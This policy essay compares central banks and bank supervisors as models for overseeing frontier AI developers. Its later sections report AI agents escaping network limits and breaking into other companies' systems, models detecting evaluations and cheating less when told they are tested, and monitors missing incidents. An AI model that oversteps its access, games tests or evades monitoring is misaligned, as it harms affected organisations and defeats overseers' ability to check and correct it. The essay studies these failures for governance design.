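# Central bank or bank supervisor: which is the better model for overseeing privately held AI?

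## What is being compared, and what terms does the comparison need?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models of the day. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) uses the term for general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Outside China, a handful of private companies build these models. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), written by a political analyst and the head of an AI company, says that those companies decide what the models can do, who gets access to them and how people may use them. The companies also guard their algorithms and computing power closely, so hardly anyone else understands what they are making.

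Control of such models could bring a great deal of power. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and his *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a kind of system that could do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone for weeks at a time, and outperform the most capable humans. A few executives with thousands of copies of that system would have a large and very skilled workforce that nobody outside the company could see. They might use it well, but the worry is about what would stop them if they didn't.

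AI companies have tried to build internal checks on their own conduct. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board the power to dismiss its chief executive, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. He was reinstated within days, and the company soon had new directors. Caputo (2024) concluded from this, in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, that safety teams inside these companies need much stronger protection from their own bosses and that some external regulation would still be necessary. So far, little external regulation includes the power to halt anything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This gap has led to proposals for an AI overseer, a public body that would check the developers of the most capable models.

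Central banks come up early in these discussions because they employ experts and governments trust them with a tool that affects the whole economy, mostly without political interference. Caputo lists the US Federal Reserve's protections: it funds itself with interest from the government securities it holds and needs no annual grant from Congress, its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can remove them only for cause. Without those protections, he suggests, a president might heat up the economy before every election. Katz and Miran (2024), in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, say the design aims to combine distance from day-to-day politics with the accountability that a democracy must demand. A similar design is attractive for AI, since elected leaders might also want to misuse the technology. By June 2023 the idea was being discussed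 on the radio, in Marketplace's *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* (2023).

The trouble with the idea is that an AI overseer, unlike a central bank setting interest rates, depends on a company to carry out its decisions. When a central bank's committee decides that borrowing should cost more, it can raise the policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets to steer the economy, that same day. No commercial bank has to agree, because the rate works through accounts that the central bank runs itself. If an AI overseer's staff decide that a new model is too dangerous to release, the model is still on a company's machines. The overseer can order, sue or plead, but somebody at the company has to withhold the model. The staff probably know about the model only because the company told them, and even a company that obeys may keep using it internally.

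So the central bank is a *custodian*, a public body that owns and operates the instrument it is responsible for. An overseer in the position just described could at most be a *supervisor*, a public body that oversees private firms. A supervisor has rights to information and discretion to intervene, but owns none of what the firms hold.

### The two jobs of a central bank

Many central banks, including the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England, set interest rates (monetary policy) and also supervise commercial banks. As supervisors, they have no direct control over the loans, deposits and trading systems, which belong to the commercial banks. They read the banks' records, question their managers, and press them to change what looks unsafe.

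Bank supervision and monetary policy are quite easy to separate. Switzerland gives supervision to a separate authority, FINMA, while the Swiss National Bank sets the interest rate. In the United States, Congress created a federal bank supervisor during the Civil War, decades before it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Rosenbacke and colleagues also point to a private forerunner, the New York clearing house, which was an association of banks. The clearing house did not need to control the money supply to examine its members when rumours spread, publish what it found, and suspend or expel the ones that failed.

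"A central bank for AI" can therefore mean two different things, and people who use the phrase don't always say which. Bremmer and Suleyman, for example, propose a "Geotechnology Stability Board" to respond when AI causes dangerous disruption across borders. *Making Rules for AI Before It's Too Late*, a short summary from Bremmer's outlet GZERO Media, likens the board's work to what financial authorities do "with monetary policy today". But the model Bremmer and Suleyman name is the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't set interest rates. There, central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors from many countries look for weak points in the financial system and coordinate national responses. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Eurasia Group, the firm Bremmer founded, says such bodies are attractive because they operate "largely above normal politics". The proposal relies on the standing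 of central bankers but includes no equivalent of their power to set interest rates, which lets them act alone.

Bank supervision looks like the closer match for AI because, in both cases, private firms hold what matters and know more about it than any official does, and the public body has to work through them. Whether the two really match depends on what exactly an AI developer holds.

### What an AI developer holds

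A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers learned in training, which are stored in a computer file. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model. Bremmer and Suleyman recount that Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic treats weights as a target for well-resourced state hackers and asks developers to guard against insiders too.

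*Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Unlike weights, compute is bulky and expensive, and it can't be sent over the internet. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a government that controls the supply of chips can restrict the training of new models more easily than the use of existing ones.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before its public release and sometimes without one. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, counts research, testing and production work among these uses. He gives three reasons for starting oversight there: internal users often get the most capable versions first, most existing regulation applies only once a product is released, and a pilot scheme confined to internal use avoids regulating released products twice. Rosenbacke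 and colleagues describe at length an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Oversight limited to product launches would not have covered these tests.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Laws need a more precise definition, and drafters usually base it on compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. Compute is only a proxy for capability, since two models trained with the same amount can differ considerably in what they can do.

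Lawmakers must also choose what the law should apply to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervision already works this way. Supervisors oversee the whole bank, including its plans, and do not wait for a particular loan to go wrong. This seems to be the only approach with much chance of working for internal deployment, because a rule about products may never apply to a model that never becomes one.

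### What makes someone a supervisor

Peter Wills gives the most developed definition of supervision in the AI literature in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. He says that supervision combines strong information-gathering powers for public servants with discretionary authority to act on what they learn, and he traces both elements to the oversight of banks.

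Information-gathering here means that supervisors receive reports and can also read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and make follow-up requests. Discretion means that they judge when and how to step in. They might start with informal advice, then require a change in practice, then delay a product, and move to formal enforcement if that fails. Supervisors need both, since they would be guessing without the information and could only watch without the discretion.

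Applied to AI, Wills's scheme would legally prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would report regularly on their testing and safety measures, and supervisors would ask for more information where something looked worrying. At first the supervisors might do little more than spread good safety practice from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They could also find out how developers use their own unreleased models.

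Wills doesn't think supervision is a good default for industry in general. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow it only where no other kind of regulation can reach the goal, the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He warns that supervisors may become too deferential to firms that could hire them at much higher salaries, that they may act arbitrarily, and that the secrets they collect make them a target for hackers. He still concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. That conclusion depends largely on his judgment that fixed rules would go out of date too quickly, so someone who thinks a few stable rules could cover the worst risks has less reason to accept it.

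Other officials and professionals do work that people easily mistake for supervision. A rule-writer sets requirements for everyone in advance, such as the minimum capital a bank must hold. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta) places supervision in a long contest between such bright-line rules and official discretion. The same agency may both write rules and supervise, but either can fail without the other. After three large US banks failed in the spring of 2023, people disagreed about whether the capital and liquidity rules had been too lax, and *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) treats supervision as a separate question. For AI, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) shows how much depends on supervision when there are few specific rules. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risks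 to an acceptable level. Somebody then has to decide what is acceptable, so the paper recommends that regulators watch developers closely and suggests that some regulators might even have permanent offices at the developers.

An auditor checks a firm's claims against a standard and reports the result. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, who can't order it to do anything. A prosecutor can use the force of the state, but generally has to suspect a breach of law before starting and then prove it in court. A supervisor can examine a firm without suspecting a breach, and can raise concerns about conduct that is legal.

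Real proposals mix these roles. Under ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), the government would write binding standards and send examiners to check that developers meet them, but it would go through the courts to block a model's development or use. The examiners would see what a supervisor sees, but the government's strongest power, blocking a model, would work more like a prosecutor's.

### Who has drawn the banking comparison

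The comparison got much more attention in 2026. In May, two professors at the Wharton School wrote that bank supervision "offers the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs". *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile post on the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes this line. It shares the professors' doubts about an agency like the Food and Drug Administration but sees no reason to expect better from another body of experts.

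In September, Amodei (2026) made the comparison from inside the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside testers who work inside a developer with continuing access much like an employee's. He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among the staff. By November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wanted legislation to include them.

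Rosenbacke and colleagues object that this puts evaluators inside the company without giving them a bank supervisor's independence or powers. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, even where a levy on banks funds it. The supervisor also has known steps for escalating a concern, ending in the power to act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. They are right about the voluntary version. Under Wills's definition, an embedded evaluator has much of the information but none of the authority, and the company can withdraw access. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract that gives an outside team the right to stop certain actions, funded by a pool that all the developers pay into. This doesn't quite produce a supervisor either, at least at first, and they accept that it would need legislation to last.

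Mehta borrows from a different part of bank oversight, the international capital rules known as Basel III, which make banks with riskier assets hold more capital. Similarly, he would score each AI model by multiplying its training compute by one factor for how autonomously it can act and another for how many systems and users it can reach. A higher score, or poor results on tests of how reliably the model behaves, would bring stricter controls, such as network isolation or more independent audits. His proposal is mostly rule-writing, although he leaves the coordinating body some discretion over how strict the controls should be. Caputo does use the Federal Reserve as a template, but for safety teams inside the companies. He wants those teams to be protected from dismissal and to have a budget that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

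In the summer of 2026, the financial model with the most political momentum was FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, rather than a central bank or a bank supervisor. FINRA is funded by the industry and gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it is not technically part of the government (Claims Journal, 2026). A Lawfare article proposed a FINRA for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made his own case for it in July, and within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports that under Google's proposal, companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of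 deployment in the United States. Because the review is tied to release, a model that a company keeps for its own use would fall outside the thirty-day window.

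## What does a central bank control without anyone's cooperation?

On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee raised the Bank's policy rate from 3.75% to 4%. Popowicz (2026), in *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, reports that eight members favoured a rise, up from three in the previous vote. The committee only had to change the interest the Bank pays on accounts held with it, which is enough to move the rates banks charge each other.

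### How the central bank sets the rate

Commercial banks keep money called *reserves* in accounts at the central bank and use it to pay one another. Suppose someone buys a house for £300,000 from a seller who uses a different bank. The buyer's bank has to pay the seller's bank, so the central bank takes £300,000 off the first bank's reserve account and adds it to the second's.

A central bank owes reserves to banks much as a bank owes deposits to its customers, and only the central bank can create them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Interest on Reserve Balances (IORB) Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the Fed adds reserves by buying government bonds from private investors and crediting banks' accounts with the price. It doesn't have to collect the money from anyone first. Reserves were about $2.9 trillion in late January 2026 (New York Fed, 2026).

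The central bank also chooses what interest to pay on reserves, which is how it puts its policy rate into effect. Suppose a bank has £100 million in its reserve account that it doesn't need tonight. At 4% a year, leaving the money there earns it about £10,960 by morning. Another bank offers to borrow the £100 million overnight at 3.5%, which would earn the first bank about £9,590. The first bank would give up £1,370 and take on a small risk that the borrower fails before repaying. It will say no, and so will any other bank with a reserve account. If the central bank were paying 3.25%, the same offer would look attractive.

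That puts a floor under the market rate. The central bank's own lending sets a ceiling, on terms that the Bank of England publishes in advance. Once a week it lends reserves for seven days at its policy rate, in whatever amount banks ask for. On any day it will also lend overnight at 0.15 percentage points above the policy rate. A bank that is £100 million short can therefore borrow for the night at 4.15%, which costs about £11,370, and has little reason to pay another bank 4.5%. It must provide collateral, such as government bonds, which the Bank of England can sell if the borrower doesn't repay.

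Banks won't lend below 4% and needn't borrow far above it, so overnight loans between them cost about 4%. The Bank of England's *Market Operations Guide* reports that since the current system began in 2009, overnight rates have on average been closer to the policy rate than at any point in the previous twenty years.

The Federal Reserve steers its own policy rate in a similar way, aiming for a range a quarter of a percentage point wide. As in the example above, banks have little incentive to lend for less than they can earn from the Fed without risk (New York Fed, 2025). But the Fed pays interest on reserves only to banks, and other institutions also lend overnight. Money market funds, which pool savers' cash and lend it for short periods, might accept a lower rate. The Fed therefore offers to borrow from them overnight at a posted rate, which keeps their lending from pulling market rates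 down.

The Federal Reserve can carry out an interest rate cut without ordering commercial banks to do anything. In its *Implementation Note issued December 10, 2025* (2025), the Board of Governors cuts the rate the Fed pays on reserves to 3.65% from the following day, and the rate-setting committee instructs the Fed's own trading desk.

The Fed pays banks roughly $106 billion a year in interest (3.65% on $2.9 trillion of reserves), and banks go along with the policy rate largely because of these payments. The Fed argues that the payments aren't a subsidy, since banks could earn similar interest on short-term government debt, and that over time its own bonds earn more than it pays out. But it has had stretches of losses, beginning in late 2022, when it raised rates to fight inflation.

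The Fed's control over its policy rate also depends on Congress, which authorised it to pay interest on reserves only from 2008. The Fed warns that if it lost this power, banks would no longer want to hold so many reserves and the policy rate would plunge. The Fed has an interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible, because a bank that earns nothing on its reserves will lend them at almost any positive rate. Before 2008 the Fed kept reserves scarce and adjusted the quantity every day until banks charged each other roughly the rate it wanted. It could return to that method, but it would first have to sell a huge quantity of bonds. A central bank can therefore act without banks' cooperation, but it still needs the legislature to leave its powers in place.

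### Who creates the money

The common claim that a central bank controls the money supply is mostly wrong, and it makes central banks look more powerful than they are.

Economists distinguish the *monetary base*, which consists of reserves and cash, from *broad money*, which is mainly the deposits that households and businesses hold at commercial banks. *Money creation in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), a Bank of England article, explains that commercial banks create most broad money by lending. When a bank lends someone £10,000 for a car, it adds £10,000 to the borrower's account and records a debt of £10,000. The bank doesn't take the money from a saver's account, so total deposits rise by £10,000 without the central bank doing anything. They fall again as the borrower repays the loan.

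The policy rate still affects the bank making this loan. Once the borrower pays the car dealer, the bank may have to send reserves to the dealer's bank, and the policy rate determines what it costs to replace them. If that cost rises, the bank will probably charge more for the next car loan and fewer people will want one. The central bank can change the price of reserves to influence how much money banks create, but the banks and their customers decide how many loans are made.

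McLeay and colleagues conclude that the Bank of England doesn't directly control the quantity of either broad money or base money. They reject the account in some textbooks, in which the central bank fixes the quantity of reserves and banks "multiply up" that quantity into loans. Their conclusion is compatible with the ECB's description of a central bank as the monopoly supplier of the monetary base. A company with a monopoly on electricity could set the price and let customers decide how much to use, and a central bank usually does much the same with reserves.

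It can also choose the quantity of reserves. Between 2009 and 2021 the Bank of England bought so many bonds that reserves rose far above what banks would have chosen to hold, peaking at £978 billion in January 2022. The Bank is now selling bonds and moving back to a system in which banks' own needs determine the total. Other people's decisions also affect the quantity. When Americans pay their taxes, money moves from banks' reserve accounts into the Treasury's account at the Fed, and reserves fall unless the Fed replaces them. A central bank's certain powers are the sole right to create base money and control of the interest rates on its own loans and deposits.

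### From the overnight rate to prices

Hardly anyone outside finance borrows overnight, so the policy rate affects inflation only if banks change their rates on mortgages, business loans and deposits, and people then change their spending. The ECB calls this process highly complex and says there is no consensus on how it works in detail.

Other forces can move the rates that matter to borrowers. In the weeks before the Fed's September 2026 meeting, interest rates on two- to ten-year US government bonds rose by around 0.35 percentage points. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) attribute part of the rise to strong economic data and the expectation of a higher policy rate. They also record other explanations from traders, including geopolitical tension and heavy borrowing by companies building AI infrastructure. The Fed had little control over either,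 though both may have made mortgages more expensive.

The effects also come with a lag. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage won't notice a higher policy rate until the fixed period ends, and a company halfway through building a factory will usually finish it. Central bankers generally expect to wait a year or more for most of the effect on inflation. The Fed raised its rate in September 2026, for the first time in three years according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high* (2026). When it left the rate unchanged in October, nobody could yet have known whether the September decision was right.

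Cutting rates gets harder as they approach zero. Cash pays no interest, so if a bank charged its customers 2% a year to hold their deposits, many would withdraw the money as cash. Economists call this limit on rate cuts the *lower bound*. It can be below zero because storing a lot of cash is inconvenient, and the Bank of England says its policy rate could go negative. But when banks can't lower deposit rates, they have less room to lower loan rates, so a further cut in the policy rate may not reach the public.

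The Bank of England dealt with this partly by giving banks four-year loans at or close to its policy rate, so that they would pass the cuts on. The scheme it launched in March 2020 lent £193 billion. Central banks have also bought bonds on a large scale with newly created reserves, a policy called quantitative easing, to try to bring down longer-term interest rates. This too works without orders, because investors sell the bonds willingly.

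It has also made central banks very large. Derby (2026), in *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise*, puts the Fed's holdings at $6.7 trillion in July 2026, down from a peak of $9 trillion in 2022 but far above the less than $1 trillion it held before the financial crisis. Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chairman in May 2026, thinks holdings this large border on fiscal policy. According to Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026), he believes they push the Fed into decisions that elected officials should make, while several other Fed officials reply that the system controls short-term rates very well. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a danger of an institution owning its instrument. The Fed could expand its use of reserves without any bank's consent, so the banks' reluctance could not restrain it.

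### The exception that compels banks

A *reserve requirement* is a legal minimum on the reserves a bank must hold, usually a percentage of certain deposits. With a requirement of 10%, a bank with $1 billion of those deposits must hold $100 million in reserves. This is an ordinary command to a private firm. The bank has to calculate its deposits honestly and comply, and someone has to check that it has done both.

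For many years the reserve requirement helped the Fed set interest rates by making banks' demand for reserves easier to predict. Banks disliked it because reserves earned no interest then, so the requirement worked like a tax, and the Fed admits that banks made wasteful transactions to avoid it. Once the Fed decided to keep reserves plentiful and steer interest rates through the interest it paid on them, it had little use for the requirement. The ratio fell to zero on 26 March 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's *Reserve Requirements*. The Board still has the legal authority to bring the requirement back, and banks in the euro area still have to hold minimum reserves.

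Judging by the American change, the Fed does not seem to have needed to compel banks. It lowered its target range three times in 2025, and the New York Fed's *Open Market Operations During 2025* records that the market rate stayed within the range all year.

Banks don't hold reserves entirely by choice. Supervisors require them to hold enough assets that they can quickly turn into cash, and reserves count toward that requirement. A firm that settles payments directly in Britain's main system for large payments must have a reserve account. A central bank can leave banks free to respond to its interest rate partly because other rules, some written by supervisors, already make reserves hard to do without.

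### What is unusual about this instrument

A central bank's most important property is probably its monopoly on reserves. A bank that dislikes the policy rate can't get reserves from a cheaper supplier or make its own. It may lobby, complain or lend less, but these actions don't by themselves change the rate. An AI overseer would face several developers, each of which can make more of what the overseer is worried about.

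The rate also takes effect without an order, so the central bank has nothing to enforce. It doesn't need to check whether a particular bank turned down the loan at 3.5%, because a bank that accepted would lose money. By contrast, a developer told not to use a model internally may gain a lot by ignoring the instruction.

A central bank can also reverse a decision easily. The Fed cut its rate in December 2025 and raised it again nine months later, and each change took a vote and an entry in its own books. This makes mistakes less harmful but doesn't undo them, since a business that went bankrupt when rates were high won't reopen when they fall. An AI overseer could reverse a decision to delay a model about as easily as a rate change, but a decision to let a company publish the model's weights would be close to permanent.

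Finally, outsiders can judge the results using statistics that commercial banks don't compile. The Fed aims for inflation of 2% a year. Its staff used official price indexes to estimate that inflation had reached 3.8% in August 2026, and they expected a government statistical agency's upcoming change in method to lower the figure to 3.6%. Both figures were well above the target. There is no similar public measure of whether AI developers are misusing their models.

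Central banks do ask banks for some information. The New York Fed surveyed nearly 100 banks, which held 75% of all reserves, to find out how their demand for reserves was changing. If the banks gave misleading answers, the Fed could set the quantity of reserves slightly wrong, but it would probably notice soon because it also watches market interest rates every day. An overseer that relied on a developer's account of its own internal deployment might have no second source to check it against.

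The Bank of England also depends on supervision when it lends, even though lending looks like the most self-sufficient part of a central bank's work. It requires borrowers to be overseen by a prudential regulator, which checks whether financial firms are sound, because collateral alone doesn't protect it enough.

The contrast with AI oversight is a matter of degree, because a central bank also depends on private firms. The policy rate reaches the economy through private banks, which decide what to charge and whom to lend to, and the Bank of England has at times had to offer them cheap funding to get its cuts passed on. But a central bank can set the rate alone, and banks then have to do business at that rate. An AI overseer can't take a comparable first step unless it holds some instrument of its own, which proposals for public control of weights or compute would try to give it. A rate rise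 cuts into the profits of a bank that ignores it and goes on lending cheaply, whereas an order to stop using a model has no effect on a developer that ignores it until somebody finds out and can do something about it.

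## What would an AI overseer have to act on, and who would tell it what it needs to know?

An AI overseer would want to influence at least six things, and private companies control all of them. Some involve a lot of physical equipment, such as a *training run*, the often months-long calculation that produces a model's weights. Others are little more than computer settings. *Staff permissions*, for example, determine which employees can copy the weights, turn off a model's safeguards or delete the *logs*, the automatic records of what people and models have done.

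| | Who holds it? | Can someone copy it? | What can an outsider observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | The developer designs the run. A cloud company may own the chips and the building. | The code and data, yes, but a second run needs the chips all over again | The rough size, from power use or cloud records |
| Weights | The developer, and any cloud company that stores a copy | Yes, and the original stays where it was | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks them |
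| Internal deployment | The developer, on its own or rented chips | Yes, up to the limit of the chips | Almost nothing |
| Release | The developer, sometimes with a cloud company that sells access | Anyone can copy published weights. Customers who reach a model over the internet don't get the weights. | The release, but not the decisions before it |
| Security | The developer and its cloud company | Does not apply | Failures that become public |
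| Staff permissions | The developer | Employees can share or steal passwords | Nothing |

If a developer rents its chips from a cloud company and refuses to stop a training run, the overseer could in principle order the cloud company to switch off the chips. That won't work if the developer owns its data centres.

The biggest difference from banking may be that AI models can be copied. Reserves leave one bank's account when they enter another's, so the central bank always knows how much each bank has, whereas a developer that sends its model's weights to someone still has them. An overseer who watched a company delete a model couldn't be sure that no other copies remained.

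### What developers know, and when

Developers choose which tests to run, and they hold the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including earlier ones about which incidents to class as minor. An overseer who receives a report on a finished model sees only the information that those decisions left in it. The report also comes late, since staff testing a new model may notice within days that it is unusually good at, say, finding flaws in software, and nobody outside the company will know until the staff tell them.

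Even an honest developer can be slow to find out what its own models have done. According to a UN panel's account, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes several missed chances to spot the activity, which involved about 1,200 agents. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also failed to act on some of the warning signs. An overseer reading even honest reports from OpenAI in June would have learned very little, because the company didn't yet understand what the traffic meant.

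Outsiders who investigated afterwards still depended on the company for information. OpenAI and two independent research groups published reports on the same day in August, but *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still listed things OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Jackson and Ford found the limits of the outside investigation more frightening than the incident. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no better access to the facts, despite its 40 experts and the General Assembly's backing. Its account of the case in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on the two companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent group that tests AI models.

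After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched for similar cases in about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a test. It found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August, after gathering transcripts to share with METR and noticing a set that the first search had overlooked. This is decent evidence that outside scrutiny helps even before the outsider has read anything. But METR was there under an agreement that Anthropic had chosen to sign, which ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented.

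Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Reading one a minute without a break would take a person more than 900 years, so Anthropic used an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access and had Claude review those. The review found nothing else as serious. An overseer that wanted to repeat this work would need the transcripts, a lot of compute and a capable AI model to do the reading. At the moment, the obvious supplier of all three is the developer, so the overseer would be relying on the company it is supposed to check.

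The company also changed its interpretation of the cases. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had seemed to believe they were attacking a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had ignored considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that it shouldn't have made such strong claims in July. The first account looks like an honest mistake made in a hurry, and an overseer who had only that account would have made the same mistake.

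The UN panel and its critics disagree about what sort of failure the OpenAI incident was. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this turns corporate misbehaviour into a technical mystery, and that the panel neglects corporate liability, which has a long record. They are right that a company which fails to act on its own engineers' warnings has a management problem, and a bank examiner would recognise it. But liability only helps once somebody knows that harm has occurred and who caused it. If the panel is right about concealment,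 both the company and the overseer will find this harder to discover.

An overseer could compare developers, an advantage no single developer has. The UN panel notes that no one organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic's January case was in its files for months, and the company started looking only because a competitor had disclosed something similar.

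### Why a bank's reports are easier to check

Banks report on themselves too, and a banker can lie to an examiner, but the examiner has several ways to catch the lie. An outside auditor has checked the bank's annual accounts against accounting standards that every large bank has to use. The bank must also report standard measures of risk, such as the capital ratio, which is the owners' money available to absorb losses divided by the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with £12 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 12%. Large banks have some freedom in estimating the weights, so the ratio can be disputed, but an examiner can compare it with last year's or with another bank's.

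Most importantly, the other party to a banking transaction keeps its own records. If a bank claims to have £50 million on deposit at another bank, the examiner can ask the other bank. Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed in its 2019 accounts to have €1.9 billion at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said the documents showing this were fake, the auditor refused to approve the accounts, and Wirecard collapsed within days. The check came far too late, since the same auditor had approved Wirecard's accounts in earlier years, but it worked because the two banks could consult their own records without relying on Wirecard.

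An AI developer's reports are much harder to rely on because there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Suppose two developers each report that their model refused 99% of dangerous requests. Each may have written its own list of requests and its own definition of a refusal, so an overseer can't tell which model is safer, or whether either is safe. A shared list would partly fix this, but someone would still have to know what to put on it. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as it later found. The company had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved by permitted means. Anthropic says it is an open research problem to design tests that show how a model will behave in actual use.

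An AI overseer also often has no second party whose account it can compare with the developer's. Hugging Face could give its own account of what happened when OpenAI's agents entered its systems, much as a second bank could describe its side of a transaction. But when a developer uses a model only on its own machines, nobody else has any records.

### When a model recognises the test

An overseer could run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, already tests some models before release. But models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers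 intend.

Regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately designed to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution until the test was over. An AI model could also behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because it may have learned what a test looks like from the enormous amount of text it was trained on.

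A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, and evidence on this is limited. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, which use tools for reading a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the review linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. This measure is stricter than AISI's because it excludes cases where awareness made no apparent difference. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An overseer would need that estimate to correct a test score.

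peralice (2026), an outside researcher, made a rough attempt to measure the effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a task designed to tempt it into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a sentence to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The results come from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If the pattern held more widely, an overseer whose tests were easy to recognise would see about a fifth of the cheating that happened elsewhere.

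Models sometimes cheat on capability tests too. UK AISI uses a monitor to detect this cheating and treats its count as a lower bound, since the monitor may miss some cases. A capability score is therefore much less reliable than an audited cash balance.

An overseer could respond by relying less on tests. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also covers monitoring a model in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers now commonly have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. But this monitoring is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the model properties it depends on and found many of them weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. Anthropic found that one of its newer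 kinds of monitor would have missed the company's most worrying incident, although another kind would have caught it.

### Misuse by insiders

So far the developer has at least wanted to know the truth. OpenAI gained nothing from its agents breaking into another company, and its staff could look for the cause without accusing their own bosses. Misuse by the people in charge is much harder to detect, and it is the danger that leads many people to want an AI overseer.

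Suppose a junior engineer secretly uses an unreleased model to trade shares. The company has a strong incentive to catch the engineer, and a manager can check the logs. Now suppose the chief executive uses the same model to plan a campaign against a politician who wants to regulate the company. The security team and the people who write the company's reports to the overseer all work for the chief executive, who may also be able to decide who sees the logs, or whether this project is logged at all. A legal right of access would help here only if it covered the logs themselves as well as the company's summary of them.

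A chief executive planning a large political operation would once have needed many researchers, writers and programmers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist. If copies of a model can do most of the work, the executive may need only a few loyal employees. Employees who come forward are probably the overseer's best source on misconduct at the top, and fewer of them would then have anything to report.

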